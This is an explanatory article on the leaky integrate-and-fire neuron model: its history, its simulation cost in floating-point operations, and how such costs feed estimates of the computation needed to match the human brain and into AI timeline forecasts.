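# The integrate-and-fire neuron in estimates of the computation needed to match the human brain

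## How the integrate-and-fire neuron works and what it costs to simulate

The leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neuron is a mathematical model that reduces a nerve cell to a single voltage. The voltage rises as inputs arrive, leaks back towards a resting level, and drops to a fixed value whenever it reaches a threshold. Neuroscientists use the model to simulate large networks because a computer can update each cell with a few arithmetic operations, and AI forecasters adopted it for the same reason.

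People who try to predict when AI will match human abilities have often started by asking how much computing power would match the human brain, as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil did in well-known forecasts. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020), written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), treats the question at much greater length. One of its four methods adds up the computation needed to simulate the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to perform the brain's tasks as well as the brain does. The total is fairly low if leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) neurons are detailed enough, but higher, possibly much higher, if real neurons do important processing that the model leaves out. These estimates cover only hardware. Somebody still has to create the software, and Carlsmith notes that training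 an AI system takes far more computation than running it once.

### Neurons, spikes and FLOP

A typical neuron has a cell body, branches (the dendrites) that receive signals, and one long fibre (the axon) that sends them. The axon of one neuron connects to a dendrite of another at a synapse, where a very thin gap separates them. Pumps in the cell's outer membrane keep ion concentrations inside and outside the cell unequal, which produces a voltage difference across the membrane called the membrane potential, written V.

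When V reaches a threshold, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in, and V shoots up and falls back. This brief all-or-nothing pulse is a spike, or action potential. It runs down the axon to the synapses, where it can release chemicals that push the next neuron's V up (excitation) or down (inhibition). A spike through a synapse is the arrival of one spike at one connection. Modellers often summarise the expected effect of that arrival in one number, the synaptic weight. Carlsmith lists several kinds of signalling that this account omits, including direct electrical contacts and chemicals that diffuse widely between cells.

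Computation is measured here in FLOPs, or floating-point operations. Each is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP/s is the number of these per second. In using this unit, Carlsmith assumes only that enough arithmetic could reproduce what the brain does, not that the brain itself does arithmetic. He also sets aside memory and the speed of moving data, which often limit brain simulations more than arithmetic does.

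### From a frog's nerve to a model neuron

Most accounts credit the model to the French physiologist Louis Lapicque and a paper of 1907. Abbott (1999), in *Lapicque's introduction of the integrate-and-fire model neuron (1907)*, gives the usual account, in which Lapicque represented the membrane as a capacitor and a resistor in parallel, postulated that the circuit would produce a spike and reset on reaching a threshold, and used the model to calculate how often a nerve fibre fires. Börgers's textbook chapter, *Linear Integrate-and-Fire (LIF) Neurons*, also attributes the model to Lapicque.

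Brunel and van Rossum (2007) translated Lapicque's original for its centenary in *Lapicque's 1907 paper*, and found that he only wanted to know how strong and how long an electrical pulse must be to excite a nerve. He worked on the frog's sciatic nerve, which drives the leg muscle, and used a gun to time pulses of a few milliseconds. The bullet started the pulse by making an electrical contact as it passed through one wire, and ended it by cutting a second wire further on. For each pulse length, Lapicque varied the voltage until the nerve responded, which he presumably judged by watching the leg.

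He then compared his measurements with a simple circuit, a capacitor with a leak. In such a circuit a steady current I raises the voltage by RI(1 − e^(−t/τ)) after a time t. R is the resistance of the leak, and τ, the time constant, is R multiplied by the capacitance. If the nerve responds once the voltage has risen by some fixed amount, then the current needed for a pulse of length t is

I(t) = I₀ / (1 − e^(−t/τ))

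where I₀ is the weakest current that works however long it lasts. A short pulse has to be strong because it has little time to charge the capacitor. A long one can be weaker, but below I₀ the charge leaks away before the voltage gets high enough.

An older rule by Georges Weiss predicted a straight line when strength times duration is plotted against duration. Lapicque's data curved slightly away from that line, as his circuit predicted, but they fit his own equation poorly. Brunel and van Rossum value the work because it tied the excitability of a nerve to τ, a physical property of the membrane.

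On Brunel and van Rossum's reading, the 1907 paper does not describe a neuron that fires repeatedly. Lapicque offered no hypothesis about how excitation produces a spike or how the membrane resets afterwards. This contradicts Abbott's account of the reset and makes it unlikely that Lapicque calculated firing frequency. Brunel and van Rossum's version is safer to rely on because they worked through the whole text and consulted two of the people who later built the model, whereas Abbott wrote a two-page appreciation.

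A. V. Hill published similar equations in 1936. George Gerstein and Benoit Mandelbrot analysed a version with no leak in 1964, and a year later Richard Stein introduced a leaky one driven by random excitation and inhibition. Bruce Knight coined the name "integrate-and-fire", which seems to have first appeared in print in 1972. Knight called the leaky version "forgetful", but Rick Purple's term "leaky" prevailed. The model became widely popular only in the 1990s, when theorists began to study networks of spiking neurons.

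### The equation and a worked example

The modern LIF neuron consists of one equation and one rule:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V_rest) + RI

If V reaches V_th, record a spike and set V to V_reset.

The term −(V − V_rest) is the leak, which pulls V back towards its resting value more strongly the further V is from it. The term RI is the effect of the input current. The time constant τ sets how fast V responds to both. In *Generalized integrate-and-fire models of neuronal activity approximate spike trains*, Jolivet, Lewis and Gerstner add an optional refractory period, a short pause after each spike during which the simulation does not update V.

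The equation does not describe the spike itself. Abbott defends this omission because spikes are extremely fast and all look much alike, so a simulation loses little by recording when the neuron fires and leaving out the voltage's rise and fall. The omission also avoids most of the computation, as the operation counts below show.

Take a cell with τ = 20 ms, a resting and reset value of −70 mV, and a threshold of −55 mV. Switch on a steady current with RI = 20 mV. The solution is

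V(t) = −70 + 20(1 − e^(−t/20))

V rises towards −50 mV, which is above the threshold. The cell fires once V has risen by 15 mV, which happens when e^(−t/20) = 1/4, at t = 20 ln 4 = 27.7 ms. V then drops to −70 mV and starts rising again, so the cell fires about 36 times a second for as long as the current lasts. With RI = 14 mV, V rises towards −56 mV, which is 1 mV below the threshold, so the cell never fires.

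A computer usually approximates this result with the forward Euler method, which advances V in small time steps. At each step it calculates the slope dV/dt from the present value of V, multiplies it by the length of the step, and adds the product to V. With steps of 1 ms, V in the example goes from −70 to −69 mV, then to −68.05, and so on. After 27 steps V is −55.007 mV, just below the threshold, and it crosses on the 28th. The simulated spike is therefore about 0.3 ms late. This error recurs at every spike, so after one simulated second the spike train lags by about 10 ms.

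### Counting the operations

The standard price list for neuron models comes from Izhikevich (2004), in *Which Model to Use for Cortical Spiking Neurons?*. Eugene Izhikevich counted the floating-point operations that each model needs to simulate 1 ms, using the Euler method and a time step that gave what he judged reasonable accuracy. For the LIF neuron he used a step of 1 ms. With the constants worked out in advance, the update has the form

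V ← V + I + a − bV

which takes one multiplication, one subtraction and two additions: four operations. Checking V against the threshold adds one comparison. (Merging V with −bV would save an operation, so nobody should treat the four as a law of nature.)

The count assumes that the input current I is already known. In a network, the simulation has to compute I by adding up the weights of all the spikes that have just arrived. A neuron with several thousand synapses, each receiving about one spike a second, receives several spikes every millisecond. At one addition per spike, summing the inputs can take more operations than updating the neuron.

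| Model | Operations per 1 ms | Multiple of LIF | Main difference from LIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky integrate-and-fire | 4 | 1 | |
| Quadratic integrate-and-fire | 7 | 1.75 | Voltage enters the equation squared |
| Integrate-and-fire with adaptation | 10 | 2.5 | A second variable slows firing after each spike |
| Resonate-and-fire | 10 | 2.5 | Voltage can oscillate below threshold |
| Izhikevich model | 13 | 3.25 | Squared voltage and a second, "recovery" variable |
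| FitzHugh–Nagumo | 72 | 18 | Two equations that trace the shape of the spike |
| Morris–Lecar | 600 | 150 | Calcium and potassium currents |
| Hodgkin–Huxley | 1,200 | 300 | Four equations for the voltage and the ion channels |

The Hodgkin–Huxley model, which Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published in 1952, simulates the sodium and potassium currents that generate a spike. It takes 300 times as many operations as the LIF neuron for two reasons. Each update takes 120 operations, 30 times as many as an LIF update, partly because the equations contain exponentials, which Izhikevich counted as ten operations each. The model also needs ten updates for every LIF update, because Izhikevich chose a time step of 0.1 ms to simulate the spike itself.

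### What the LIF neuron leaves out

Izhikevich weighed these computing requirements against 20 behaviours that real neurons show when an experimenter injects simple pulses of current. The LIF neuron reproduces three. It fires regularly under steady input, it can fire slowly when the input is weak and faster when it is strong, and it acts as an integrator, which means that it responds best to inputs that arrive close together.

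Many of the LIF neuron's limitations come from having V as its only variable. Each spike resets V to the same value and erases the cell's history, so under a steady current the intervals between spikes are all the same length. The LIF neuron therefore can't reproduce the behavior of the most common excitatory cells in the mammalian cortex, which fire quickly at first and then slow down (spike-frequency adaptation). It also can't reproduce cells that fire in bursts, or that fire once when the input begins and then fall silent.

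Because the equation is also linear, V always moves directly towards V_rest + RI and never overshoots. A LIF neuron therefore can't oscillate below the threshold, so it can't resonate with inputs at a particular frequency. It also can't fire the rebound spike that many neurons produce when inhibition ends, because V only rises gradually back to V_rest.

The fixed threshold removes more of a real neuron's behavior. Izhikevich called it a common misconception that biological neurons have one, and he illustrated the point with a pulse that raises V by 10 mV. The pulse doesn't fire the cell on its own, but it does shortly after a brief inhibitory pulse, because the inhibition has lowered the threshold. In a LIF neuron, the inhibition would leave V further from the threshold and make firing harder. Real cortical cells can also delay firing by tens of milliseconds in response to a weak but sufficient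 input. The LIF cell in the example took 27.7 ms to fire, but only because V took that long to reach the threshold. The cell spikes as soon as V reaches the threshold, and it doesn't spike if the current stops a moment earlier.

Izhikevich blamed most of these gaps on the model having only one variable. But by his own account the quadratic model, which also has one variable, lacks some of them. Its spikes come with a delay, its threshold shifts with activity, and it can either rest or fire steadily under the same input, depending on what happened before. So some of the gaps come from the integrate-and-fire model's linearity, and the quadratic model closes those with three extra operations. Adaptation and bursting do require a second variable.

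Izhikevich called the LIF neuron "one of the worst models to use in simulations" and made an exception only for researchers who want to prove results mathematically. But the same table suggests that correcting the model's shortcomings would add little to an estimate of the brain's computation. With suitable settings of its four parameters, the Izhikevich model can reproduce all 20 behaviours using 13 operations per millisecond, compared with 4 for the LIF neuron. This roughly triples the computation needed to update the neuron but doesn't change the computation needed to process its inputs. Estimates of the brain's computing power differ by factors of thousands, so a factor of three makes little difference.

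Stefan Mihalas and Ernst Niebur achieved a similar variety of firing patterns without the squared term by adding a few internal currents to the LIF equation, each of which decays exponentially. According to BrainPy's *(Niebur, et. al, 2009) Generalized integrate-and-fire model*, a documentation page for a brain-simulation library, the model can generate most of the known firing patterns with the right parameters. By Izhikevich's way of counting, each extra current would take about two operations per step, one to shrink it and one to add it in.

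In their talk slides, *A Generalized Linear Integrate-And-Fire Neural Model Produces Diverse Spiking Behaviors*, Mihalas and Niebur (2008) also disputed the scoring. They joked that the ranking made Izhikevich's model more biologically plausible than "the real thing", and objected that most of the model's components have little physical meaning. They have a point. The score counts firing patterns, and Izhikevich left a square blank wherever he had failed to find working parameters within a reasonable time, even if the model could produce the pattern in principle. This may have favoured his own model, which he knew better than anyone. But their objection is about plausibility and doesn't affect the operation counts. A more serious limit for brain estimates is that all 20 tests inject current into a cell with a single voltage, so they can't reveal anything that a real neuron computes in its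 dendrites before the current reaches the cell body.

### The same models at equal accuracy

Skocik and Long (2014) challenged these operation counts in *On the capabilities and computational costs of neuron models*. Izhikevich had used different time steps for different models, and a model appears to need less computation if its simulation uses long steps and tolerates large errors. Skocik and Long instead compared the models using steps short enough for accurate solutions. The LIF neuron still needed the fewest computations, but the Hodgkin–Huxley and Izhikevich models, which differ 92-fold in the 2004 table, needed similar amounts.

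Valadez-Godínez, Sossa and Santiago-Montero (2017) ran a larger comparison in *How the Accuracy and Computational Cost of Spiking Neuron Simulation are Affected*. They simulated the LIF, Izhikevich and Hodgkin–Huxley models under constant currents that produced about 70, 90 or 120 spikes a second, using three numerical methods and five time steps from 0.0001 to 1 ms. They checked each run against a very fine simulation of the same model. A step of 0.01 ms gave all three models their best overall score, which combined running time, spike timing and voltage. At those settings the Hodgkin–Huxley model took only 24 to 40 per cent more processor time than the Izhikevich model, whereas the 2004 counts imply a difference of about 9,130 per cent.

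Most of that collapse can be explained. At equal time steps, Izhikevich's own figures are 120 operations for Hodgkin–Huxley and 13 for his model, a ratio of about nine. But his model sharply resets both of its variables at every spike, which introduces an error each time. To keep it accurate, Valadez-Godínez and colleagues had to use a method that evaluates the slope four times per step, while plain Euler, which evaluates it once, was enough for Hodgkin–Huxley. That brings the ratio down to a little over two. The software may explain some of the remaining difference. They timed programs written in Python, an interpreted language that spends much of its time on overhead, which would tend to hide differences in the arithmetic.

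The LIF neuron still needed the least computation. In the runs at 70 spikes a second over 100 ms, the Izhikevich model took about five times as long as the LIF neuron, compared with a factor of 3.25 in the 2004 table. The Hodgkin–Huxley model took only about seven times as long, compared with a factor of 300 in the table. These ratios depend on the software, and well-optimised code would probably push the Hodgkin–Huxley ratio back up.

 

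"Accuracy" in both recounts means fidelity to the model's own equations. A perfectly solved LIF neuron may still be a poor copy of a living cell, so these results don't show which model a brain simulation needs. They do matter for the figure of four operations, which assumes steps of 1 ms. In the same 100 ms runs, Valadez-Godínez and colleagues scored spike timing on a scale where 1 means that every spike falls within 2 ms of its proper place and 0 means no better than chance. The LIF neuron scored 1 with steps of 0.1 ms, but with steps of 1 ms it scored 0.06 and fired six spikes instead of seven. Whether a brain simulation needs timing that exact is an open question. Shorter steps require more computation, with 40 operations per millisecond at a step of 0.1 ms and 400 at 0.01 ms. The choice of time step can therefore change the computation needed for a LIF neuron by more than a switch to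 the Izhikevich model would, according to Izhikevich's original counts.

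## From operations per spike to a figure for the whole brain

Simulating an LIF neuron takes arithmetic to add in each arriving spike and to update the voltage between arrivals. Carlsmith estimates these separately, as synaptic transmission and firing decisions, and then asks whether learning and other kinds of signalling would add much. He leaves out the rest of the cell's chemistry, arguing that a process inside a neuron can affect the brain's performance only by changing the signals the neuron sends to other cells.

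### How many spikes arrive

The human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons (the best count is nearer 86 billion). Most estimates give each neuron 1,000 to 10,000 synapses on average, or 10^14 to 10^15 in total. Multiplying the total by the average firing rate gives the number of spikes that pass through synapses each second. People have been making this calculation since at least the 1980s, and Carlsmith found that their answers differed mainly because they used different synapse counts and firing rates. Some assumed 100 spikes a second, while he uses 0.1 to 1.

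Energy is the main reason the rate is so low. Every spike lets ions cross the membrane, and the cell uses energy to pump them back. In 2003 Peter Lennie calculated how many spikes the human cortex has enough energy to produce. *Metabolic Estimates of Rate of Cortical Firing* (AI Impacts, 2015) sets out his calculation, which starts from brain scans of glucose use. These imply that the cortex consumes about 3.4 × 10^21 molecules of ATP (the cell's fuel) per minute. Blocking the ion pumps with a drug cuts energy use by about half, so the pumps account for 1.7 × 10^21. Holding cells at their resting voltage uses 1.3 × 10^21 of that, which leaves about 3.9 × 10^20 for spikes. Each spike uses about 2.2 × 10^9 molecules, so the cortex has enough energy for about 3 billion spikes a second. It has 19 billion neurons, so each fires about 0.16 times a second on average.

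The weakest number is the energy per spike, which Lennie scaled up from estimates for rats. AI Impacts had little confidence in the scaling. But the energy supply still tightly limits how high the estimated firing rate could be. If all of the cortex's energy went to signalling, the rate would rise about eightfold, to a little over one spike a second. Carlsmith adds that, by Lennie's figures, an average of 1.8 spikes a second would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses.

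Recordings from living brains often show higher rates, up to about 10 spikes a second, and the experts Carlsmith consulted tended to assume 1 to 10. But electrodes are more likely to pick up active cells, and by one estimate more than 90 per cent of neurons in the cat's primary visual cortex may fire so rarely that recordings miss them. A bigger weakness is that Carlsmith applies his range to the whole brain, while Lennie's calculation covers only the cortex, which holds about a fifth of the brain's neurons. If the true average were 10 spikes a second, the top of Carlsmith's range for synaptic transmission would rise tenfold.

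His numbers give a range from 10^13 spike arrivals a second (10^14 synapses at 0.1 spikes a second) to 10^15 (10^15 synapses at one spike a second).

### Why one operation per arrival, and why a hundred

In the simplest LIF network, an arriving spike adds the synaptic weight to the receiving neuron's membrane potential. Carlsmith counts this addition as 1 FLOP, which gives 10^13 to 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain.

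Each spike arriving at a synapse requires an addition but no multiplication, because a spike either arrives or doesn't. Artificial neural networks multiply each input by a weight before adding it up because their inputs are graded numbers, which people often compare to firing rates. The addition doesn't need to be very precise either. Most of the estimates Carlsmith collected put the information in a synaptic weight at a few bits, and he guesses that 8-bit numbers would be enough, whereas a standard FLOP uses 32-bit numbers.

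In a real synapse, channels open and close over several milliseconds, so the current rises and fades instead of arriving all at once. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar allowed 40 FLOP per spike for this response. A spike also sometimes releases no transmitter at all. Carlsmith uses 100 FLOP per arrival to cover Sarpeshkar's figure and leave some room for anything else he may have missed, which raises the top of the range to 10^17 FLOP/s. The 100 is a safety margin, not a figure derived from a model of the synapse, and he says that his low and high values are "neither principled nor fully independent".

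The same margin has to cover learning. A Hebbian rule, which changes a synapse's weight according to the activity on both sides of it, takes perhaps 3 to 5 FLOP per update. Gradient descent, the standard way to train artificial networks, takes roughly twice the computation of running the network without learning. New synapses and neurons grow too rarely to add much computation. But nobody knows which learning rule the brain uses, and Carlsmith treats learning as a significant source of uncertainty.

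Carlsmith expects the other kinds of signalling to add little, mostly because they are slower, less precise or less common than spikes, or less clearly relevant to what the brain does. Glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells, are about as numerous as neurons but use far less energy. Direct electrical contacts between neurons are harder to dismiss because they pass current continuously, so a simulation might have to update them at every time step. With steps of 1 ms and chemical synapses that receive about one spike a second, the electrical contacts would have to be about 1,000 times rarer than chemical synapses to be left out of the total. He leaves them out because experts seem to regard their role as minor, which is a fairly weak reason.

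### Five operations per millisecond

Simulating one LIF neuron for one millisecond takes five operations: four to update V and one to compare it with the threshold. The simulation performs them every millisecond, whether or not a spike arrives, so they should not be counted per spike. One neuron therefore takes 5,000 FLOP/s, and 10^11 neurons take 5 × 10^14 FLOP/s.

That total is surprisingly large next to the synapses' total, since there are 1,000 to 10,000 synapses for every neuron and at least one expert told Carlsmith that the neurons' own updates would be negligible. It is large because the simulation updates each neuron 1,000 times a second, while a synapse receives a spike at most once a second. On Carlsmith's figures, a neuron receives between 100 and 10,000 spikes a second. At 1 FLOP per spike, these require less computation over much of that range than the 5,000 FLOP/s needed to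 update the neuron's voltage.

Carlsmith bases his own estimate for firing decisions on three models other than the LIF neuron. The lowest figure comes from the ReLU, a simple function in many artificial networks that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Computing one ReLU per neuron every 10 ms takes 10^13 FLOP/s for the whole brain. The Izhikevich model, at 13 FLOP per millisecond for each neuron, takes about 10^15 FLOP/s, which he calls a decent default. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, at 1,200 FLOP per millisecond, takes about 10^17 FLOP/s, which he thinks is more than necessary. The LIF neuron takes slightly less computation than the Izhikevich model.

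Both halves of the calculation give a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. The two ranges don't confirm each other because, by his own account, Carlsmith began with 1 FLOP per arriving spike and then checked how much a margin above that would cover.

### What the bookkeeping does to the total

All the figures in this table describe the same simple neurons and synapses. They differ only in when the computer does the arithmetic.

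| What the computer does | Sum | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Adds one weight per arriving spike | 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals × 1 | 10^13 to 10^15 |
| Updates each neuron every 1 ms | 10^11 neurons × 1,000 steps × 5 | 5 × 10^14 |
| Updates each neuron every 0.1 ms | 10^11 neurons × 10,000 steps × 5 | 5 × 10^15 |
| Updates a neuron only when a spike arrives | 10^13 to 10^15 arrivals × 15 | 1.5 × 10^14 to 1.5 × 10^16 |
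| Updates every synapse every 1 ms | 10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 1,000 steps × 1 | 10^17 to 10^18 |

A simulation that updates neurons at fixed time steps must also add the incoming weights, so its total computation is the first row plus the second or third. With 1 ms steps, this is about 5 × 10^14 to 1.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s.

The 15 operations in the fourth row assume that each spike shifts V instantly and no other current flows. V then decays towards rest between arrivals, so the computer can update the neuron only when a spike arrives and calculate the whole decay at once. With V measured from its resting value, each update takes one subtraction to find the time elapsed, one multiplication to scale that by the time constant, about ten operations for the exponential (Izhikevich's allowance), one multiplication to shrink V, one addition for the new weight, and one comparison with the threshold.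 This is also more accurate than stepping through time, because a decaying voltage can't reach the threshold between arrivals and so the simulation misses no crossings.

The shortcut takes fewer operations than updating the neuron every 1 ms only if the neuron receives fewer than about 360 spikes a second. Compared with updates every 0.1 ms, the break-even point is about 3,600. Much of Carlsmith's range lies above 360 spikes a second, so for many neurons the plain 1 ms update would take fewer operations, if its timing is precise enough.

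The method in the last row requires the most computation. Carlsmith counts no operations for a synapse while no spike is arriving, but he notes that some experts routinely count operations at every time step. Switching from his method to theirs multiplies the computation for synapses by 1,000 to 10,000, because a synapse goes through 1,000 time steps a second and receives between 0.1 and 1 spikes. He lists this among the main reasons his range could be too low.

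For LIF neurons, his choice is easy to defend. An idle synapse with a fixed weight requires no computation. Even if each spike produces a current that rises and fades, currents with the same time course add up, so the computer can keep one running total for each neuron instead of a separate record for each synapse. Constant updates would be necessary only if something at an idle synapse kept changing in a way that the computer couldn't work out when the next spike came.

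### Higher figures from brain emulation

Estimates of the computation needed to copy a brain are usually larger than estimates for matching its abilities. In their 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated the computation needed at many levels of detail. Carlsmith gives their range as 10^15 FLOP/s for a model of neuron populations to 10^43 for the random behaviour of single molecules. For a network of spiking neurons, the level closest to an LIF simulation, they gave 10^18. Carlsmith suspects an error, since the method they use elsewhere would multiply 10^15 entities by 10 FLOP and 1,000 steps a second, which makes 10^19. With either figure, most of the difference from his own estimates comes from counting operations for every synapse at every step. In an informal poll at a workshop on emulation, attendees placed the necessary detail between this level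 and a simulation of the cell's metabolism, at 10^25 FLOP/s, but people who attend such workshops are not a random sample of neuroscientists.

*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates the computation needed in two scenarios. The minimal one uses LIF neurons whose synapses produce a current that rises and fades. The more detailed one divides each neuron into five compartments with Hodgkin–Huxley currents, and its synapses weaken or strengthen briefly with use. Neither includes long-term learning, so the emulated brain couldn't form new memories. The report counts half-precision (16-bit) operations in both, and the main version updates every neuron and synapse at fixed time steps, typically of 0.1 ms.

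They concluded that a mouse brain would need a fairly small cluster of GPUs, the processors that also run most AI systems. A human brain would need a very large cluster, but one within reach of the biggest AI companies. Their example was xAI's Colossus, whose 100,000 GPUs had a theoretical peak of more than 10^20 half-precision FLOP/s.

The requirement is so high mainly because there are so many synapses to update so often. According to the website of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, the mouse brain has about 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre and a volume of 420 to 460 cubic millimetres, which makes roughly 2.2 × 10^11 synapses. Updating each one 10,000 times a second takes 2.2 × 10^15 updates a second. A human brain with 10^14 to 10^15 synapses would need 10^18 to 10^19 updates a second, and each update may take several operations. Updating the neurons takes far less computation,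 about 5 × 10^15 FLOP/s for the human brain.

Most of the gap from Carlsmith therefore comes from counting 10,000 updates a second at a synapse where he counts one spike or fewer, not from a disagreement about neurons. When Zanichelli and colleagues recalculated their estimates with synapses that compute only when a spike arrives, the requirement fell by several orders of magnitude, even in the richer scenario, where the neurons still took fixed steps.

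Current software makes this saving hard to achieve. Zanichelli and colleagues report that few GPU simulation tools support event-driven updates, and that in a large, densely connected network, tracking all the events can cancel the gain. They also found that memory and the links between chips are more limiting than arithmetic. Over the past two decades, peak processing speed has grown about threefold every two years, memory bandwidth by a factor of 1.6, and bandwidth between chips by 1.4. A computer with 10^15 FLOP/s available could still be far too slow at moving the brain's synaptic weights.

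### Enough, required and equivalent

Carlsmith summarised his longer work in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). He thinks that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to match the human brain's performance, given the right software. He puts the probability that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is required below 10 per cent.

Carlsmith uses a bridge to explain the difference between how much computation is enough and how much is required. If you want to build a brick bridge over a river and the only existing one contains 100,000 bricks, you know that 100,000 is enough, but not how many are required, because a cleverer design might use half as many. Similarly, if a simulation with LIF neurons could do everything the brain does, the computation it used would be enough, but a program organised quite differently might do the same work with less. Carlsmith therefore finds it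 easier to argue that a figure is enough than that anything smaller would fail.

He avoids the word "equivalent", which older forecasts used. Asking how many bricks a steel bridge is equivalent to has no clear answer until somebody says what the comparison is for. His best-guess median of about 10^15 FLOP/s is for running one particular type of brain model, although people often misquote it as a measurement of the brain's speed.

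The figure of 10^21 is based on physics as well as neuroscience. Erasing a bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy (Landauer's principle), and a perfectly efficient computer doing ordinary 8-bit arithmetic on the brain's 20 watts could manage about 10^21 FLOP/s. Carlsmith doesn't regard this as a strict ceiling, since the brain needn't compute the way a chip does, but several of the experts he asked were confident that matching the brain would take less. He also compared image-recognition networks with the part of the brain that processes vision and got 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s for the whole brain, but he gives this result little weight because he had to make up several of the inputs.

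### From running a brain to training an AI

Moravec and Kurzweil used figures of this kind to ask when a computer as powerful as the brain would become affordable. By Carlsmith's median estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s, such a computer is already affordable. When he wrote, a processor that cost about $10,000 could perform up to 10^14 FLOP/s, so ten of them would reach the median for about $100,000. But this comparison leaves out the computation needed for training. One image classifier that Carlsmith cites takes about 10^10 FLOP to label a picture and took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

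His colleague Ajeya Cotra tried to include the computation needed for training in her 2020 draft report on "biological anchors". She assumed that an AI system able to transform the economy would take around 10^16 FLOP/s to run, ten times Carlsmith's median, and then estimated the training computation in several ways. One of the lowest estimates started from a human childhood and youth: 10^15 FLOP/s for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, is 10^24 FLOP. The highest, about 10^41 FLOP, added up the computation of all nervous systems over the course of evolution. For the estimates in between, she used trends from machine learning to estimate how much data a network of the right size would need. She combined the results with projections of hardware prices, better algorithms and spending, and got a median date of around 2050 for such a system, which she moved to around 2040 two years later.

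In this scheme, an error in the brain estimate also changes the training estimates. If the brain needs ten times as much computation as Carlsmith thought, the childhood estimate rises tenfold, and the estimates based on machine learning rise by more, because larger networks also need more data.

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, criticized the use of the brain's computation to estimate how much computation training would need. He argued that evolution, a growing child and a machine-learning algorithm use computation so differently that the amount one needs is a very poor guide to the amount another needs. Google's language model PaLM is evidence against the most literal version of the comparison. Its training in 2022 used more than 10^24 FLOP, but it was nowhere near matching an adult human in general ability. Cotra had given that version's estimate little weight,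 and her range covered 17 orders of magnitude partly because nobody knew which comparison to trust.

By 2025 forecasters had more direct evidence. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and his co-authors, based its dates largely on the growing length of the software tasks that AI systems could complete. A forecast of that kind doesn't use a brain estimate, so a thousandfold error in Carlsmith's range wouldn't change it.

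## How well point neurons reproduce real cells and circuits

Carlsmith's lower figures rest on the assumption that a point neuron, a model with a single voltage, can reproduce a neuron's firing well enough for the brain to perform its tasks. Researchers have compared point neurons with the recorded spikes of single cells, and have also connected thousands of point neurons to see whether the network behaves like part of a brain.

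### Predicting the spikes of one cell

The usual experiment injects a fluctuating current into the cell body of a neuron in a slice of brain tissue. The current imitates the combined input of many synapses. Modellers use the current and part of the recorded response to set their model's parameters. For the rest of the recording, they receive only the current and must predict when the cell fired.

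In 2009 the International Neuroinformatics Coordinating Facility ran this experiment as a public competition and received 33 submissions. Modellers fitted their models to 38 seconds of activity and predicted the spikes in another 22 seconds. *How good are neuron models* (Gerstner and Naud, 2009) reports that the winner correctly predicted 59.6 per cent of the spikes of a pyramidal cell (the main excitatory cell type in the cortex) and 81.6 per cent of those of an interneuron, which connects to cells nearby and usually inhibits them.

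These percentages look worse than they are, because a living cell doesn't repeat itself exactly. If the experimenter injects the same current twice, some spikes recur at the same moment, while others shift or disappear. On average, no model can predict a cell better than one run of the cell predicts another. Naud and Gerstner (2012), in *Can We Predict Every Spike?*, explain how the competition allowed for this. A predicted spike counted as a match if it fell within 4 ms of a recorded one, and the score was

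Γ = (matches − chance matches) / [½(N_model + N_cell)(1 − chance matches/N_cell)]

where N_model and N_cell are the numbers of spikes. Suppose the model and the cell each fire 100 times in 10 seconds. Random firing at that rate would produce about 8 matches. If the model achieves 60, its score is 52/92, or 0.57. If two runs of the cell score 0.75 against each other, the model has captured about 75 per cent of what anyone could have predicted.

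With this correction, the winner's score on the pyramidal cell was 76.2 per cent, although the same chapter also gives 71.6. A plain LIF neuron can't score above 38 per cent on the same task.

The winning model, by Ryota Kobayashi and colleagues, was an integrate-and-fire neuron with a moving threshold. Each spike raises the threshold, which then falls back, so a cell that has just fired a lot is harder to fire again. The plain LIF neuron lacks this effect, called spike-frequency adaptation. The rise in threshold has three components, which decay over 10, 50 and 200 ms. Kobayashi and colleagues fixed those times in advance and searched for the best size for each component, so their model had fewer free parameters than any other in the competition.

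That result counts against the plain LIF neuron but hardly affects the low estimates of the brain's computation. If each component of the threshold takes about two operations, the winning model needs about 11 operations per step, compared with five for the plain LIF neuron, or about 10^15 FLOP/s for the whole brain with 1 ms steps.

| Model | What it adds to LIF | Cell and input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
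| Plain LIF | Nothing | Pyramidal cell, current into the cell body | At most 38% of predictable spikes |
| 2009 winner | Moving threshold | Same task | 76.2% of predictable spikes |
| Adaptive exponential model and Spike Response Model | Adaptation, or other after-effects of each spike | Pyramidal cells, current into the cell body | 60–82% of predictable spikes |
| Same two models | Same | Fast-spiking interneurons, current into the cell body | 60–100% of predictable spikes |
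| Pillow and colleagues' retinal model | A filter for the light signal and a current after each spike | Retinal ganglion cells, light on the retina | 91% of the variance in average firing |

The ranges in the third and fourth rows come from Naud and Gerstner (2012), *The Performance (and Limits) of Simple Neuron Models*, as Carlsmith quotes them. Naud and Gerstner also explain why using a moving threshold instead of an adaptation current often makes no difference to the spike times. Raising the threshold after a spike creates the same gap between voltage and threshold as lowering the voltage by the same amount.

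Jonathan Pillow and colleagues published the retinal model in 2005. Carlsmith lists it as a leaky integrate-and-fire (LIF) model, though it adds an after-spike current to the plain LIF neuron to carry the effects of earlier firing. Pillow and colleagues showed a pseudo-random light stimulus to macaque retinas in a dish and recorded from the ganglion cells, whose axons form the optic nerve. The 91 per cent in the table measures how well the model predicted a cell's firing averaged over repeated showings, which is a slightly different test from matching individual spikes.

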